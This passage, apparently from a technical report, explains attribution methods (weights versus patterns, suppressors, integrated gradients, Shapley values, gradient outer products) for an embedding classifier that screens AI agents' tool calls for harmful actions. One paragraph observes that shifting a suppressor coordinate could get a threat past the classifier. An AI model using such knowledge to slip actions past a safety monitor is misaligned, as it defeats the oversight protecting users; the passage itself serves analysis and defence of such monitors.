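The contrast likely arises because gte-Qwen2 receives a task instruction with each text, so it can leave out information the task doesn't need. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated that describing its embeddings would take about 22 numbers with classification instructions and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or for judging similarity.

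Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, show that the surviving numbers need not be original coordinates. In one of their methods, they kept the few directions along which the embeddings varied most, rotated these at random and rounded the results. For gte-Qwen2, this shrank each embedding from 114,688 bits to at most 11, yet logistic regression kept 99.5% of its original score when classifying texts from these few random mixtures of directions.

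With so much redundancy, "the coordinate that mattered" may have no clear meaning. Suppose two coordinates both equal a signal $s$. Classifiers with the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all output $s$ for every text, but the importance that a ranking by weight gives each coordinate would vary from one classifier to another. Removing either coordinate and retraining the classifier would not hurt performance, so neither seems to matter, yet removing both would leave the classifier with no input.

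A trained head has fixed weights, so it does use particular coordinates. The experiments above retrained the classifier after each cut. Without retraining, an MLP that had learned to use all 384 coordinates might fail if it lost half of them. The experiments do suggest that another head could have used different coordinates and been about as accurate.

### Coordinates that only cancel noise

A classifier may even give a large weight to a coordinate that says nothing about the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, illustrate this with two coordinates:

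$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the signal and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. In an action classifier, $s$ might be how threatening a message is and $d$ how formal it is. Because $x_2$ measures only formality, it can't be used on its own to tell whether a message is a threat. But the best linear classifier computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so its weights are 1 and −1. A variable like $x_2$ is called a suppressor because the classifier uses it to remove the disturbance from $x_1$.

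Suppressors can make the contributions to a single prediction misleading. The table shows two messages that are equally threatening but differ in formality:

| Message | $s$ | $d$ | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal threat | 2 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Informal threat | 2 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

For the informal threat, all the evidence for the "harmful" label seems to come from the formality coordinate. The classifier has actually removed the effect of formality completely, but a developer might conclude that it is biased against informal language.

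Gjølbye and colleagues describe a remedy for linear classifiers from earlier work by Haufe and others, which separates a classifier's weights from its pattern. The weights specify how to combine the coordinates to estimate the signal. The pattern describes how the coordinates change when the estimated signal changes. For a classifier with one output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

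Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the classifier's output, divided by the variance of the output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, the example gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

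The output's variance is $\sigma_s^2$, so the pattern is (1, 0), with the suppressor's entry equal to zero. For several outputs, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_X W \Sigma_S^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs.

### Weights and patterns in trained probes

In real classifiers, weights and patterns can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports measurements of both for 150 probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's internal states. The probes covered 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two language models. Each probe predicted whether inserting an internal state from step-by-step reasoning into a run without written reasoning would lead the model to the right answer.

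The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The corresponding angles are about 73 and 77 degrees, so the two vectors were closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Rotating the internal states would rotate both vectors together and leave the angle between them unchanged. The mismatch therefore doesn't come from the arbitrary choice of axes, and describing the classifier by directions instead of coordinates doesn't remove it.

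This gap does not measure how many suppressors the probes used, because weights and patterns also differ when some coordinates vary more than others, even if every coordinate carries information about the label.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine for weights was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, but for patterns it was 0.99 in both. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so weights trained on separate data might differ even more. The probes' performance hardly changed between versions, so stable performance does not guarantee stable weights.

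The patterns were so stable partly because they depend mostly on the data. Their median cosine with the difference between the two classes' average states was 0.99, and computing that difference doesn't require training a probe. A pattern may therefore describe what distinguishes the classes but reveal little about the particular classifier.

The main defence of weights is that they correctly describe what a linear classifier computes. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1. Someone who could make that change might get a threat past the classifier, and a reader of the pattern would miss this risk because its entry for $x_2$ is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues define suppressors as features that can influence predictions, so crediting suppressors is a mistake only if the explanation is meant to show which features carry information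 about the label.

A pattern can also have nonzero entries for coordinates that the classifier ignores. Suppose the embedding has a third coordinate, $x_3 = s$, to which the classifier gives zero weight, so changing $x_3$ never changes the prediction. The covariance of $x_3$ with the output is still $\sigma_s^2$, so its entry in the pattern is 1, the same as for $x_1$. With embeddings as redundant as those in the truncation experiments, a pattern could include many such coordinates.

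| Coordinate | Weight | Pattern | Carries information about the label | Affects the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = s + d$ | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| $x_2 = d$ | −1 | 0 | no | yes |
| $x_3 = s$ | 0 | 1 | yes | no |

A developer needs the weights to predict what an edit to the embedding will do, but would learn more from the pattern about how harmful actions differ from safe ones in the embedding.

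### Patterns for nonlinear classifiers

The hidden units of an MLP also compute weighted sums, so they can cancel noise as a linear probe does. But the MLP's local weights change from one activation region to another, so a single pattern for the whole dataset may describe none of them well. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore propose PatternLocal, which computes a separate pattern for each prediction.

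PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation of the classifier around the input. The approximation can come from gradients or from a method such as LIME, and for a ReLU head the local weights provide an exact one within the activation region. The method then takes training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and measures how each coordinate varies with the approximation's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$. In one version, the local pattern is

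$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\Pi}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\Pi}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The subscript $\Pi$ marks the weighting by distance, and $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate when there is little data. PatternLocal uses the approximation's output rather than the true label because an explanation based on the true label would describe the task instead of the classifier.

Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The coordinates are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of

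$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

At a point where $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the local weights of $f$ are 1, 2 and 1. The suppressor $x_3$ has the same weight as $x_1$, although it carries no information about the label. Its covariance with the local output is $\sigma_d^2(1 - 2 + 1) = 0$, so PatternLocal assigns it no importance. In a simulation of this problem, LIME, gradients and KernelSHAP assigned the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

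This calculation assumes that coordinates vary together near the input as they do across the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, a distance weighting that treats all directions alike can remove the correlations that reveal a suppressor. The local pattern then becomes proportional to the local weights, and $x_3$ gets credit again. A large neighbourhood avoids this but may cover regions where the classifier follows different rules.

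Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images of simple shapes against noisy backgrounds, where they knew which pixels determined the label. It consistently outperformed the other explanation methods, assigning less importance to irrelevant pixels. They ran a second test on brain scans with artificial lesions. Both tests used images, and the shape benchmark had 40,000 examples per dataset.

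An action classifier may not have enough data for PatternLocal, which needs a representative set of training examples near each input. The method normally reduces the number of features first, for example by grouping pixels into patches, but embedding coordinates have no such natural groups. The covariance matrix of 384 coordinates has 73,920 distinct entries, and 123 labelled actions would provide few neighbours for any one blocked message. A developer could add unlabelled tool calls, since the method uses the classifier's outputs instead of true labels, but they would have to resemble the calls that the classifier screens.

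## Scoring coordinates with gradients and Shapley values

Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values score each coordinate by its effect on the classifier's output. All three compare the embedding with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of anything notable. Their scores can differ even for a classifier with only two input coordinates, and they also change if the developer picks another baseline or rotates the embedding's axes.

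### Three scores for one prediction

Let $x$ be the embedding, $x'$ the baseline and $m$ the logit margin. Occlusion replaces one coordinate with its baseline value and records how far the margin falls:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_i = m(x) - m(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

The toy classifier has a margin of 3 at (2, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), occluding $x_1$ gives the point (0, 1) and occluding $x_2$ gives (2, 0). The margin is 0 at both points, so each coordinate scores 3.

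Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which moves all the coordinates together along a straight line from the baseline to the embedding. A coordinate's score is the distance it travels times the average gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

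In the toy classifier, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) crosses one boundary. For the first third of the way only the difference unit is on, and the gradient is (−1, 1). After that both units are on, and the gradient is (1, 3). The scores are therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\left(-\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3\right) = \tfrac{7}{3}$$

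Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In a classifier, the coordinates are the players. Starting from the baseline, coordinates switch to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and each one's score is the average change in the margin when it switches. If $v(S)$ is the margin when only the coordinates in the set $S$ have switched, the score is

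$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ coordinates. The toy classifier allows two orders. Whichever coordinate switches first leaves the margin at 0, and the other then raises it to 3. Each coordinate averages 0 and 3, for a score of 1.5.

| Method | Baseline | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum |
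|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weight times value | none | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| All three baseline methods | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three, with axes turned 45 degrees | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Occlusion's scores add up to twice the margin because the prediction requires both coordinates. Removing either one eliminates the entire 3-point margin, so occlusion gives each a score of 3.

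Shapley values avoid this double counting, but they depend only on the margin at four points: (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Integrated gradients also depends on the gradients along the line from the baseline to the embedding. On the first third of that line, $x_1$ contributes negatively to "harmful" through the difference unit, which lowers the total attribution for $x_1$.

Changing the baseline to (1, 1) leaves only one point of the margin for the scores to account for, because the margin there is already 2. $x_2$ gets no credit because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. The classifier also labels (1, 1) "harmful", so these scores explain why the margin is 3 instead of 2, but not why the label is "harmful" instead of "safe".

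Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the methods agree. Each hidden unit then depends on a single coordinate, so the margin is a sum of two functions, one of each coordinate, with no joint effect to divide. For integrated gradients, the average gradient is the same vector before and after the turn, and only its division among the axes changes. Occlusion and Shapley values also test different points. In the original coordinates, the mixed points are now (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with margins of 4 and −1.

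### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty network, so they listed properties, or axioms, that any good method should have. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, added several from the economics of cost sharing.

| Axiom | Requirement | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values, fixed baseline |
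|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scores add up to $m(x) - m(x')$ | no | yes | yes |
| Dummy | A coordinate that never affects the output scores 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable coordinates with equal values score the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If the output never falls as a coordinate rises, raising the coordinate never lowers its score | yes | no | yes |
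| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to values | no | yes | no |

A plain gradient can be zero for an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives $x$ a score of 1 because it adds up the gradient along the line from 0 to 2, which includes the part where the function rises.

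The axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, indifference to units of measurement and demand monotonicity, along with some technical conditions. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leaves only integrated gradients. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Shapley values give 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the coordinates. For the smaller of two numbers at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

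*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized Shapley values under the name SHAP, partly by showing that only one additive method satisfies a short list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the method is unique only after one chooses how to define the model's output when some features are missing. Different choices produce different Shapley values.

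Some fast versions also break implementation invariance, an axiom that the exact methods satisfy. It requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP works backwards through a network one layer at a time, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its scores can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, Deep SHAP gives the first two inputs 1/4 each and the third 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two first. If the network starts with the last two, the first input gets 1/2 instead. Exact Shapley values give each input 1/3 in both cases. A developer who runs SHAP software on an MLP should therefore check which approximation it uses.

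### Cost for 384 coordinates

Occlusion needs 385 evaluations of a head that takes 384 numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and taking smaller steps if they don't.

A head with one hidden layer of ReLU units doesn't need the approximation, because each unit switches at most once along a straight line. Let $f_j$ be the fraction of the line on which unit $j$ is on, $w_{ji}$ its weight on coordinate $i$, and $v_j$ its weight in the margin. Then

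$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_j v_j\, w_{ji}\, f_j$$

In the toy classifier, the fractions are 2/3 for the sum unit and 1 for the difference unit, so the formula gives $x_1$ a score of $2(2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 1) = \tfrac{2}{3}$, as before.

Exact Shapley values require the margin for every subset of coordinates, and 384 coordinates have about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general. A developer can instead estimate the values by averaging over random orders of the coordinates. A thousand orders take 384,000 evaluations, or about 19 billion multiplications for a head with 128 hidden units, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise Shapley values for requiring too much computation, using the larger example of a 10,000-pixel image and a large network.

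Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores at once by fitting a linear regression to the classifier's outputs for many subsets of coordinates. The regression gives the most weight to subsets with very few or very many coordinates. With 384 coordinates, the subsets of size 1 get about 96 times as much total weight as the subsets of size 192.

### What a neutral embedding could be

A black image is a natural baseline for an image classifier, but embeddings have no obvious equivalent. The zero vector is the usual choice. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it isn't a valid input for a text network, but defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. This defence of zero for word vectors doesn't extend to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which embeds whole texts as vectors of length 1, so unimportant texts are as far from zero as important ones.

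The average of the training embeddings can also serve as the baseline. For a linear classifier with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a coordinate's SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, its weight times its difference from the average. In the earlier example, the 17th coordinate is 0.05 and its weight is 0.8, so it contributes 0.04 towards "harmful" with a zero baseline. If its training average is 0.06 and we use that as the baseline, it contributes −0.008, which is evidence for "safe". The average also depends on the mix of actions in the dataset, and its length is less than 1 unless all the embeddings are identical.

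The embedding of an empty text at least comes from the encoder and has the right length. But a head trained only on tool calls may give an empty text any label. If the blocked message has a margin of 2.0 over "safe" and the empty text has a margin of 1.5, the scores account for only the remaining 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys an absence of signal. They require both because an adversarial input can score zero and still contain plenty of structure, which would then affect the attributions.

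Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to fit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan, they would use a baseline that matches the applicant on all features the applicant can't change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive credit. A developer who wants to know why the classifier labeled a message "harmful" rather than "safe" could use the embeddings of safe messages sent with the same tool as baselines. Averaging the scores over many of these keeps the result from depending on a single message.

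### Vectors that no text would produce

Every method with a baseline tests the head on altered vectors, many of which the encoder could not have produced. Setting one typical coordinate to zero only shortens a unit-length embedding to about 0.999, but Shapley values also require vectors with half the coordinates set to zero, which have a length of about 0.71. The line used by integrated gradients also leaves the unit sphere, and its midpoint between two perpendicular embeddings has a length of about 0.71.

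Correcting the length would not solve the problem, because an encoder computes all its coordinates from the same text and they vary together. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimate that about 22 numbers can describe some embeddings with 3,584 coordinates, which suggests that real texts occupy very little of the space. Changing one coordinate and holding the others fixed will nearly always produce a point outside the part they occupy. For instance, if two coordinates are always equal, occluding either one creates a combination that no real text produces.

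The head's behaviour on such vectors may be an accident of training. Swapping some coordinates between two embeddings generally produces a vector with a component outside the span of Agent Action Guard's 123 training embeddings, and the training data don't constrain the head's weights in those directions. Two heads that agree on every training example can therefore give the swapped vector different margins, which can lead to different Shapley values.

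Integrated gradients is safer in one respect, because the line from the baseline to a training embedding never enters the unused dimensions if the baseline is zero or another training embedding. But the gradient can still have a component in those dimensions. Adding a vector $p$ from the unused dimensions to a hidden unit's weights leaves the margin unchanged along the line but changes the individual scores by amounts that sum to zero. The scores can therefore pass the completeness check and still depend on parts of the weights that the training data didn't constrain.

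### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Replacing missing coordinates without regard to the ones that remain gives interventional Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values instead average over the inputs that would plausibly occur alongside the known coordinates. With $\bar S$ for the missing coordinates, the two definitions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[m(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[m(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

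Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average but then assume that features are independent to simplify the computation. Under that assumption, the conditional average equals the interventional one.

An example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no inputs, whether a message contains a threat and whether the agent is using a messaging tool. Half the calls in the data contain threats, and the inputs are both yes or both no in 90% of calls. The classifier outputs 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise, regardless of the tool. For a threat sent with the messaging tool, the output is 0.5 above average.

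| | Threat | Messaging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The conditional version credits the tool because knowing the tool helps predict the output, even though changing the tool would never change it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two main positions on which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on inputs that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

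*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. The interventional version suits someone debugging a head, who needs to know what it uses. Someone studying which features accompany harmful actions may prefer the conditional version. Both versions can still give credit to suppressors. In the earlier example of an informal threat, the interventional scores for $x_1$ and the formality coordinate $x_2$ are −1 and 3. If threat level and formality are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the conditional scores are 0.75 and 1.25.

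*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values are also much harder to estimate, because they require a model of how the features depend on each other. The simplest estimate averages over training examples that match the known coordinates exactly. Real-valued coordinates almost never match exactly, so fixing any one of them leaves only the example being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same score, whatever the classifier computes. With 384 coordinates and a margin 2 points above average, each would score about 0.005. Including near matches avoids this, but in their tests on diabetes data the scores changed with how close a match had to be.

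### The impossibility theorem

Developers often infer more from a score than its definition supports, for example that raising a coordinate with a positive score would raise the margin. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than random guessing for any method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

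The toy classifier provides a counterexample. At (1.2, 0) its margin is −0.8. With a zero baseline, only $x_1$ differs from the baseline, so any complete method that gives unchanged coordinates no credit must give $x_1$ a score of −0.8. But both hidden units are on at this point, and raising $x_1$ increases the margin by 1 per unit. The method would give $x_1$ the same score for a second classifier with margin $-\tfrac{2}{3}x_1$, where raising $x_1$ lowers the margin, so a developer can't tell from the score which classifier produced it.

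Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any two patterns of behaviour near an input, such as rising or falling, or changing or staying flat. They make two assumptions:

- The coordinate can take values beyond the range in question, and the baseline puts some weight on those values. For a coordinate of 0.05 and a zero baseline, the question must therefore concern changes smaller than 0.05.
- The possible classifiers include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this.

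Under these assumptions, a coordinate can have any score, whatever the classifier's behaviour near the input. The proof adjusts the classifier far from the input, which changes the score but not the nearby behaviour.

Suppose a user has a rule for predicting from the score whether the margin rises or falls. The rule has a worst success rate among classifiers whose margin rises and another among those whose margin falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here. Flipping a coin already reaches a sum of 1, with rates of 0.5 and 0.5, as does always answering "rises", with rates of 1 and 0.

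The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a rule could still do well on the classifiers that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks and 20 test examples for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

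The scores can still explain the difference between an embedding and its baseline, but these results show that they can't be relied on to predict the effect of a small change. For a small enough change, the local weights of a ReLU head already give the exact effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task and then query the model directly. Their example has ten features and a classifier whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether changing the features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach can't cover all combinations of 384 coordinates.

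Questions about one coordinate take much less computation to answer. As a single coordinate varies, the margin of a head with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units is piecewise linear, with at most 128 bends. Evaluating the margin at the bends and the two ends of the range gives its exact maximum and minimum. Occlusion also queries the model directly, and it correctly shows what would happen if one coordinate took its baseline value. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion because occlusion isn't complete.

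Embedding coordinates are often correlated, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that different models can fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many trained models, so that correlated features receive similar credit. A developer would then learn which group of coordinates such heads tend to use, but not which ones the deployed head used.

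### Shapley values for game actions

Two related studies apply Shapley values to the 16 learned features that an Atari-playing program uses to pick its moves. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 games and computed 16 Shapley values for each game state. They grouped these sets of values into as many clusters as the game has moves, then picked a state near the boundary between each pair of clusters.

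This gave 36 boundary states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine moves, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18. Qian and Zhao recorded the original program's move in each state, then fitted decision trees and regressions to those moves. Trees are often used for this purpose. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts them in 17 of 34 works that imitate a game-playing or control program with a simpler model.

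One of Qian and Zhao's Ms. Pac-Man trees outputs move 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Someone with the 16 numbers can use this rule to predict the tree's move, but the rule doesn't show whether feature 12 responds to a ghost, a wall or the score display. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning.

The simpler models also didn't always behave like the programs they were meant to explain. One logistic regression chose the same move as the original in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but scored poorly. A Road Runner tree matched its original's move in only 54.7% of states and scored slightly higher. A high game score therefore doesn't make a tree a good explanation, because a tree can play well without choosing moves the way the original does.

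ReShap, the follow-up by Qian and colleagues, fitted the simpler models to every state the program visited instead of a few boundary states. The table shows how much of the original programs' reward these models obtained. PPO and DQN are two algorithms for training the original program.

| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
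| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression did badly because it treated move numbers as quantities, as if move 7 lay halfway between moves 6 and 8. The same problem can affect the Shapley values. For a program that always picks one move per state, both studies define $v(S)$ as an average of move numbers, so renumbering the moves would change the scores. Their formula for programs that output probabilities avoids this because it uses the probability of one chosen move.

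On Lunar Lander with DQN, the tree agreed with the original program in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the regression earned over four times as much reward. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and agreement as secondary. This ranking suits someone who wants a simple program that plays well, but agreement matters more for finding out why the original program chose a move.

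ReShap doesn't use the Shapley values to build its trees or regressions, so how well these perform isn't evidence that the Shapley values are right. The study's test of human understanding also has a problem, because its four questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree from the earlier study. The worked example in ReShap's own Ms. Pac-Man tree instead splits on features 13, 7 and 11, at thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08.

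Lunar Lander's eight inputs are named physical quantities such as position, speed and angle, which makes the results easier to interpret. Vertical velocity had the largest Shapley values under all three training algorithms in the study. One decision tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling and not rotating too fast to one side, a rule that a reader can compare with what a pilot would do.

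For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues had a language model describe the tree's decision. The description begins, "The agent executed Action 7 because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold". It is easier to read than the tree but contains no more information. To learn what F13 represents, someone would have to look at the screens where it is high and low, then change those screens and see whether its value changes.

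### Dimension 414

In *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, Sivalingam and Thayasivam studied a setup closer to an MLP head on a fixed embedding. WavLM, a speech model, represents each short slice of audio as 768 numbers at each of 13 layers. For every layer, they trained three MLPs, each with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, to detect whether a sound is voiced, fricative or nasal. They then applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline and averaged the scores over the test sounds.

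Dimension 414 ranked first in 38 of the 39 classifiers and second in the other. Its average score was positive for voiced sounds and negative for fricative and nasal ones. In some layers it also correlated strongly with properties of formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which suggests that it carries information about speech.

The ranking method could also have favoured dimension 414 because it averages positive and negative scores, which can place an uninformative coordinate above a useful one. For example, two coordinates could both have a weight of 0.5 in a linear classifier. One is +1 for voiced sounds and −1 for all others, so it separates the classes perfectly, but with equal numbers of both kinds of sound, its scores of 0.5 and −0.5 average to 0. The other is always 4, so it can't distinguish any sounds, but it ranks first because its average score is 2.

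Dimension 414 could have an extreme average value, as some coordinates do in the text encoders that Takeshita and colleagues tested. It would then score high in every classifier under a zero baseline. Its recurrence across layers is weaker evidence than 13 independent results, because each transformer layer adds to the previous layer's vector, so an unusual coordinate tends to stay unusual.

Sivalingam and Thayasivam leave tests with other baselines and random seeds to future work. Using the average embedding as the baseline would give a constant coordinate a score of 0, and averaging the absolute values of the scores would stop opposite effects from cancelling. If dimension 414 still ranked first, that would be much better evidence that the classifiers use it to tell sounds apart.

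## Finding the directions the classifier is sensitive to

Dimension 414 is one of 768 axes, and rotating the embedding would spread its information over many others. A developer can avoid depending on the choice of axes by attributing the prediction to directions instead of individual coordinates. Some methods compute the directions from the classifier's gradients, and a person then has to interpret them. Others start with a human concept, such as deleting data, and measure how the classifier's output changes as the embedding moves in that concept's direction.

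### Averaging the gradients

The gradient of the logit margin $m$ points in the direction in which a small move raises the margin fastest. In a ReLU head it equals the local weights, so it can change from one activation region to the next. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients at $n$ embeddings into one matrix:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla m(x_i)\,\nabla m(x_i)^\top$$

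For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$v^\top G\, v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(v \cdot \nabla m(x_i)\big)^2$$

This is the squared rate at which the margin changes along $v$, averaged over the embeddings. The top eigenvector of $G$ is the direction with the highest average, and its eigenvalue is that average. Each later eigenvector is the most sensitive direction at right angles to the earlier ones.

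In the toy classifier, the gradient is (1, 3) at the point (2, 1), where both hidden units are on. At (1, 2) only the sum unit is on, and the gradient is (2, 2). The two points give

$$G = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 3.5 \\ 3.5 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are about 8.53 and 0.47, and the top eigenvector is about (0.50, 0.86). The margin rises along it at a rate of 3.10 per unit at (2, 1) and 2.73 at (1, 2). Along the other eigenvector, (0.86, −0.50), the rates are smaller in magnitude, at −0.64 and 0.73.

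Rotating the embedding by $Q$ changes $G$ to $QGQ^\top$. The eigenvectors of $G$ rotate with the embedding, and its eigenvalues stay the same. The table shows this for the toy classifier.

| | Original axes | Axes turned 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) |
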